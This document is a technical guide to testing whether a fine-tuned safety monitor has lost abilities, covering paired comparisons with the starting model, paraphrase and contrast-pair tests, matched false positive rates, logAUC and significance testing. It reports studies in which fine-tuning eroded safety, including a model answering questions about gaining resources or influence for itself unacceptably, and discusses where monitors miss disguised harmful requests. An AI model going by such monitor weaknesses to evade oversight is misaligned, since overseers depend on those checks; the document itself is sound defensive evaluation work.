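A developer can find out what a monitor lost in fine-tuning by giving the monitor and its starting model the same tests. One overall score isn't enough because it can hide individual changes. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) studied how fine-tuning changes a chat model's behaviour. In a preliminary run, the average over seven kinds of behaviour didn't change, although two of the seven had clearly shifted. A monitor needs separate tests for unrelated language tasks, changed instructions, familiar meanings in new forms, and harms absent from the training data.

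### Keep the starting model

Before training, the developer should save the starting model, its prompt and its settings, and later run every test on both the starting model and the fine-tuned one. If the budget allows, the developer should also test a control copy trained for just as long on varied text. Kaplan used a similar control, comparing models fine-tuned on harmful medical advice with a copy fine-tuned on correct answers to the same questions. That copy refused 79% of harmful requests, compared with 87% for the unmodified model. Some of the change may therefore come from fine-tuning of any kind, though the test was too small to confirm the difference.

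Running the starting model twice is a quick check on the set-up. Kaplan calls this a null test, because the true difference is zero and any measured difference is noise. A monitor's score comes from the probabilities of its answer tokens, so two runs should agree almost exactly. A noticeable gap suggests a fault, such as a changed prompt template.

If the monitor can reason before it answers, the developer should test it with reasoning on and off. Kaplan trained one copy of Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice that was three-quarters harmful, then asked it questions about gaining resources or influence for itself. With reasoning on, it gave acceptable answers about as often as the copy trained on correct advice, but with reasoning off, it did so 30 percentage points less often. If an operator turned off a monitor's reasoning to save money, that could similarly expose a change that earlier tests had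 missed.

### Choose the four tests

IFEval and MMLU-Pro are convenient tests of unrelated language tasks, but Martin and Roger found that a model can pass both and still ignore a new question. The developer should add a task closer to the monitor's work, such as sorting customers' messages by purpose. On multiple-choice questions, comparing the probabilities of the answer options is best, because a monitor that now answers "safe" by default would otherwise score zero on questions it could still answer.

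To test whether a monitor follows a changed instruction, the developer takes texts like the training data and asks the monitor a question unrelated to harm, as Martin and Roger did when they asked whether the user was French. The correct answer should be "yes" equally often for harmful and harmless texts. If the monitor is still detecting harm instead, its AUC on the new question will be about 0.5. The developer can confirm this by checking whether the same scores have a high AUC against the harm labels.

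Testing whether a monitor recognizes the same meaning in a new form takes two sets of texts. One contains paraphrases, which shouldn't change the verdict. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) had a language model reword chatbot replies and discard any rewording that changed the meaning. Their label flip rate is the share of original replies with at least one paraphrase that reversed the monitor's verdict. For Llama Guard 3 8B, the rate was 0.25% among replies it had confidently rated safe and 50% among those it had confidently rated unsafe.

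The label flip rate rises with the number of paraphrases, so both models must receive the same ones. If each paraphrase had an independent 5% chance of reversing the verdict, at least one of ten would reverse it for about 40% of the originals. A low flip rate alone doesn't show understanding, because a monitor that labels everything safe has a flip rate of zero. One training method that Pinneri and Louizos tried lowered the flip rate partly by pushing all the scores towards "safe", and accuracy fell.

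The other set therefore needs pairs of nearly identical texts with opposite labels. For example, one message might ask how pensioners can recognise a telephone scam, and the other how to run one. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) recommend that experts write such variations by hand, without checking them against a model, so that the test isn't skewed towards one model's weaknesses. Roughly 1,000 examples took them about a week of one person's work. They count a model as consistent only if it gets every version right. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a similar method for training data, in which each harmful subcategory has a harmless counterpart with the same topic and vocabulary but a different intent.

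These pairs can expose a monitor that reacts to words rather than their meaning. *XSTest* (2023) attributes chat models' refusals of harmless requests to "lexical overfitting", or oversensitivity to certain safety-related words. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) reports the same problem in fine-tuned safety classifiers, which also make the opposite mistake of labelling harmful prompts safe. On two test sets with many disguised requests, this opposite mistake made up 64% and 69% of the classifiers' errors.

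Testing how a monitor handles a kind of harm absent from its training data requires another training run. The developer removes every example of one harm category, fine-tunes a new copy on the remaining data, and tests it on the removed category. Removing one dataset may not be enough, because another may contain similar examples. Fomin's probes caught about 71% of plain harmful requests when one of the two datasets of such requests was left out of training, but only 45% when both were left out. If another training run costs too much, the developer can test the monitor on texts from a source not used in training, after removing any duplicates.

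### Compare at the same false positive rate

F1 isn't a fair way to compare results from test sets with different shares of harmful inputs. A monitor that catches 80% of harmful inputs and flags 5% of harmless ones has an F1 of 0.86 if half the inputs are harmful, but only 0.24 if 1% are.

Comparing recall at each model's default threshold can also mislead. Fomin's probe caught 71.2% of jailbreaks at its default threshold, while Meta's detector PromptGuard 2 caught 48.5%. But the probe also flagged 6.8% of harmless prompts, compared with 0.4% for PromptGuard 2. When Fomin raised the probe's threshold until it flagged 0.4% of harmless prompts, it caught 20.4% of the jailbreaks.

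To match two models at a false positive rate of 1%, the developer scores 3,000 harmless texts with each model and sets each threshold so that it flags 30 of them. The developer should then measure recall on other texts, so that the threshold doesn't fit the test by chance. Each source needs its own harmless texts, since the best threshold can vary between datasets. In Fomin's tests, the threshold with the best F1 ranged from 0.01 on some datasets to 0.73 on another.

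AUC avoids the choice of threshold, but most of it comes from false positive rates that no operator would accept. Cunningham and colleagues note that recall at a single low false positive rate is also too noisy, because it can depend on a handful of texts. AUC on a log scale is a compromise. If R(f) is the recall at a false positive rate of f, it is

logAUC = ½ ∫ R(f) d(log₁₀ f), from f = 0.001 to f = 0.1

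LogAUC is the average recall over false positive rates from 0.1% to 10%, taken on a log scale. It equals the area under the recall curve divided by two, because the range covers two factors of ten. Suppose recall is 0.30 at a false positive rate of 0.1%, 0.50 at 1% and 0.80 at 10%. With straight lines between these points on the log scale, recall averages 0.40 over the lower half of the range and 0.65 over the upper half, so the logAUC is 0.525. Random guessing gives a logAUC of about 0.02, compared with 0.5 for ordinary AUC.

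### Effective robustness

A model that improves on familiar data usually improves on new data too. Effective robustness is the part of its performance on new data that the familiar score doesn't predict. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, define it as

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁(f) and acc₂(f) are model f's accuracy on familiar and new data, and β gives the accuracy on new data of ordinary models that match f on familiar data. Taori and colleagues estimated β by fitting a line to the results of 78 ordinary image classifiers. They also define relative robustness as a model's accuracy on new data after a change in training minus its accuracy on the same data before the change.

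Suppose ordinary models with 80% accuracy on familiar data reach 70% on new data, and those with 95% reach 88%. A starting model scores 80% on familiar data and 70% on new data, and the monitor fine-tuned from it scores 95% and 76%. The monitor's relative robustness is +6 points, because training raised its accuracy on new data from 70% to 76%. Its effective robustness is −12 points, because it generalises much less well than ordinary models with the same accuracy on familiar data, which reach 88%. The gap between familiar and new scores widens from 10 to 19 points, which could make the training look harmful.

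Negative relative robustness is therefore better evidence of a lost ability than negative effective robustness, which is a reason not to trust the score on familiar data. Calculating effective robustness for monitors would also require estimating β from many models' results on the same two test sets, whereas a developer can calculate relative robustness with only the monitor and its starting model.

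### Check that the difference is larger than chance

Both models answer the same questions, so the analysis should compare them question by question. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of the difference as

SE = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 · SE_A · SE_B · r)

where r is the correlation between the two models' scores. If each model's standard error is 1.5 points, the standard error of the difference is 2.1 points with no correlation and 1.5 points with a correlation of 0.5.

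For right-or-wrong answers, McNemar's test does this by ignoring every question on which both models are right or both are wrong. Let b be the number that only the starting model gets right and c the number that only the monitor gets right. If training made no difference, b and c should be about equal, and

(b − c)² / (b + c)

should exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time.

Comparing the two models' AUC, or their recall at a matched false positive rate, requires a paired bootstrap. The developer draws a new test set at random from the old one, allowing repeats, and calculates the difference between the models' scores. After 10,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences form a 95% confidence interval. Paraphrases of one text must stay together in each draw, because they aren't independent evidence. Miller found that ignoring such groups can make a standard error three times too small.

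Small tests can detect only large losses. Miller calculates that, under typical assumptions, an evaluation needs about 969 independent questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference. Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many questions. Kaplan's set of 35 harmful requests could reliably detect only changes of at least 11 to 23 points. *evalci* (2026) points out that a 2-point gap is often noise even with a few thousand questions.

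Testing for a low false positive rate takes many harmless texts. If the true rate is p, the chance of no false alarms in n independent texts is (1 − p)ⁿ. For n = 3,000, that chance falls to 5% when p is about 0.1%, so a monitor that flags none of 3,000 harmless texts could still have a false positive rate close to 0.1%. Supporting a claim that the rate is at most 0.05% would take about 6,000 texts with no false alarms.

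Running four tests also raises the risk of a false positive. If training had no effect and the tests were independent, at least one would reach the 5% significance level 19% of the time. Requiring the 1.25% level for each test lowers this to about 5%.

A test that finds no loss is more convincing if it can detect a known one. Kaplan trained models on increasing shares of harmful advice to see how much produced a measurable change. Training with a single fixed prompt made Martin and Roger's models ignore new questions, so a monitor's developer could deliberately train one copy this way. If the changed-question test can't distinguish that copy from the starting model, the test isn't sensitive enough.

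These statistics all describe one trained monitor, which may be all an operator needs. A claim about the training method requires several runs with different random seeds, which change things like the order of the examples. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned small chat models on harmless instructions, using five seeds for each set-up. In the most extreme case, the model carried out 73% or 82% of unsafe requests depending on the seed. Two runs can also have the same average but disagree about individual texts, so *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) recommends measuring how often their predictions match.

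### An invented example

Suppose a company fine-tunes a general-purpose model to detect fraud and cyberattacks, leaving harassment out of the training data. The harassment test uses 1,000 harassing and 3,000 harmless messages. The following results are invented.

| Test | Measure | Starting model | Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar harms, for reference | AUC | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Exam questions | Accuracy | 62% | 61% |
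| Changed question | AUC | 0.95 | 0.73 |
| 400 near-identical pairs | Harmful version scores higher | 88% | 85% |
| Held-out harm | AUC | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Held-out harm | Recall at a threshold of 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.47 |
| Held-out harm | False positive rate at a threshold of 0.5 | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| Held-out harm | Recall at a false positive rate of 1% | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Different problems leave different patterns in such a table, and each has a further test that can confirm it.

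| Pattern | Likely problem | Further test |
|---|---|---|
| Recall changes at the old threshold, but AUC and recall at a matched false positive rate don't | Threshold shift | Set a new threshold on separate harmless texts and measure recall on fresh ones |
| The changed-question score falls while exam scores hold | Lost instruction following | Delete a category from the policy and see whether the monitor stops flagging it |
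| Familiar scores rise, but scores on near-identical pairs or new sources fall | Shortcut | Change only the suspected feature, such as layout or a keyword, and see whether the scores follow it |
| Scores fall on all four tests, including exam questions | Broad forgetting | Compare with a copy trained for just as long on varied text, then try a probe or brief retraining |

The company's monitor has a threshold shift on harassment. It separates harassment from harmless messages as well as before, but its F1 at the old threshold drops from 0.80 to 0.63. A lower threshold should recover the missed cases but also produce more false alarms.

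The monitor does have a problem with the changed question. When the company compares its answers to that question with the harm labels, the AUC is 0.99, so the monitor is still detecting fraud and cyberattacks. The company then calculates the AUC on the changed question separately for harmful and harmless texts and gets 0.94 in each group, almost the same as before training. The monitor can still tell which texts deserve a "yes", but it greatly raises the "yes" score of every harmful text. Its ability to answer the changed question is therefore mostly hidden, and training on general instructions may restore it.

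The results for the near-identical pairs are inconclusive. The starting model alone ranks 42 pairs correctly and the monitor alone ranks 30, so McNemar's statistic is 12²/72 = 2.0, well below the 5% significance threshold of 3.84. A loss is still plausible, because the 90% confidence interval runs from a loss of 6.5 points to a gain of 0.5. Kaplan would report this as an equivalence bound of 6.5 points, the largest change that remains plausible. The company would need about 1,600 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting a true loss of 3 points.

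Exam accuracy fell by only one point, so there is no sign of broad forgetting.

### What the tests miss

The procedure can find a loss only on the kinds of input that the tests include. Gardner and colleagues say their contrasting examples have only "negative predictive power", meaning they can show that a model has a problem but not that it has none. A monitor could pass all four tests and still have lost the ability to understand a dialect, a file format or a kind of harm that they don't cover.

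The test sets may also miss the same cases as the training data, especially if the same language model wrote both. Fomin warns that withholding one dataset at a time underestimates the problem when the datasets were built in similar ways. This method also doesn't measure how well a monitor performs against people who study it and adapt their messages to get past it.

Reviewing a random sample of real traffic can turn up unexpected failures, but it takes a lot of work. If one message in a thousand is harmful and the monitor catches 80% of those, a reviewer would expect to find fewer than one harmful message among 3,000 that it didn't flag.

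A more efficient method is to run the starting model on the same traffic and review the messages that it scores as much more harmful than the monitor does. These messages are the most likely to reveal an ability that training weakened. This method won't catch harms that both models miss, so the developer also needs reports from users and outside testers.
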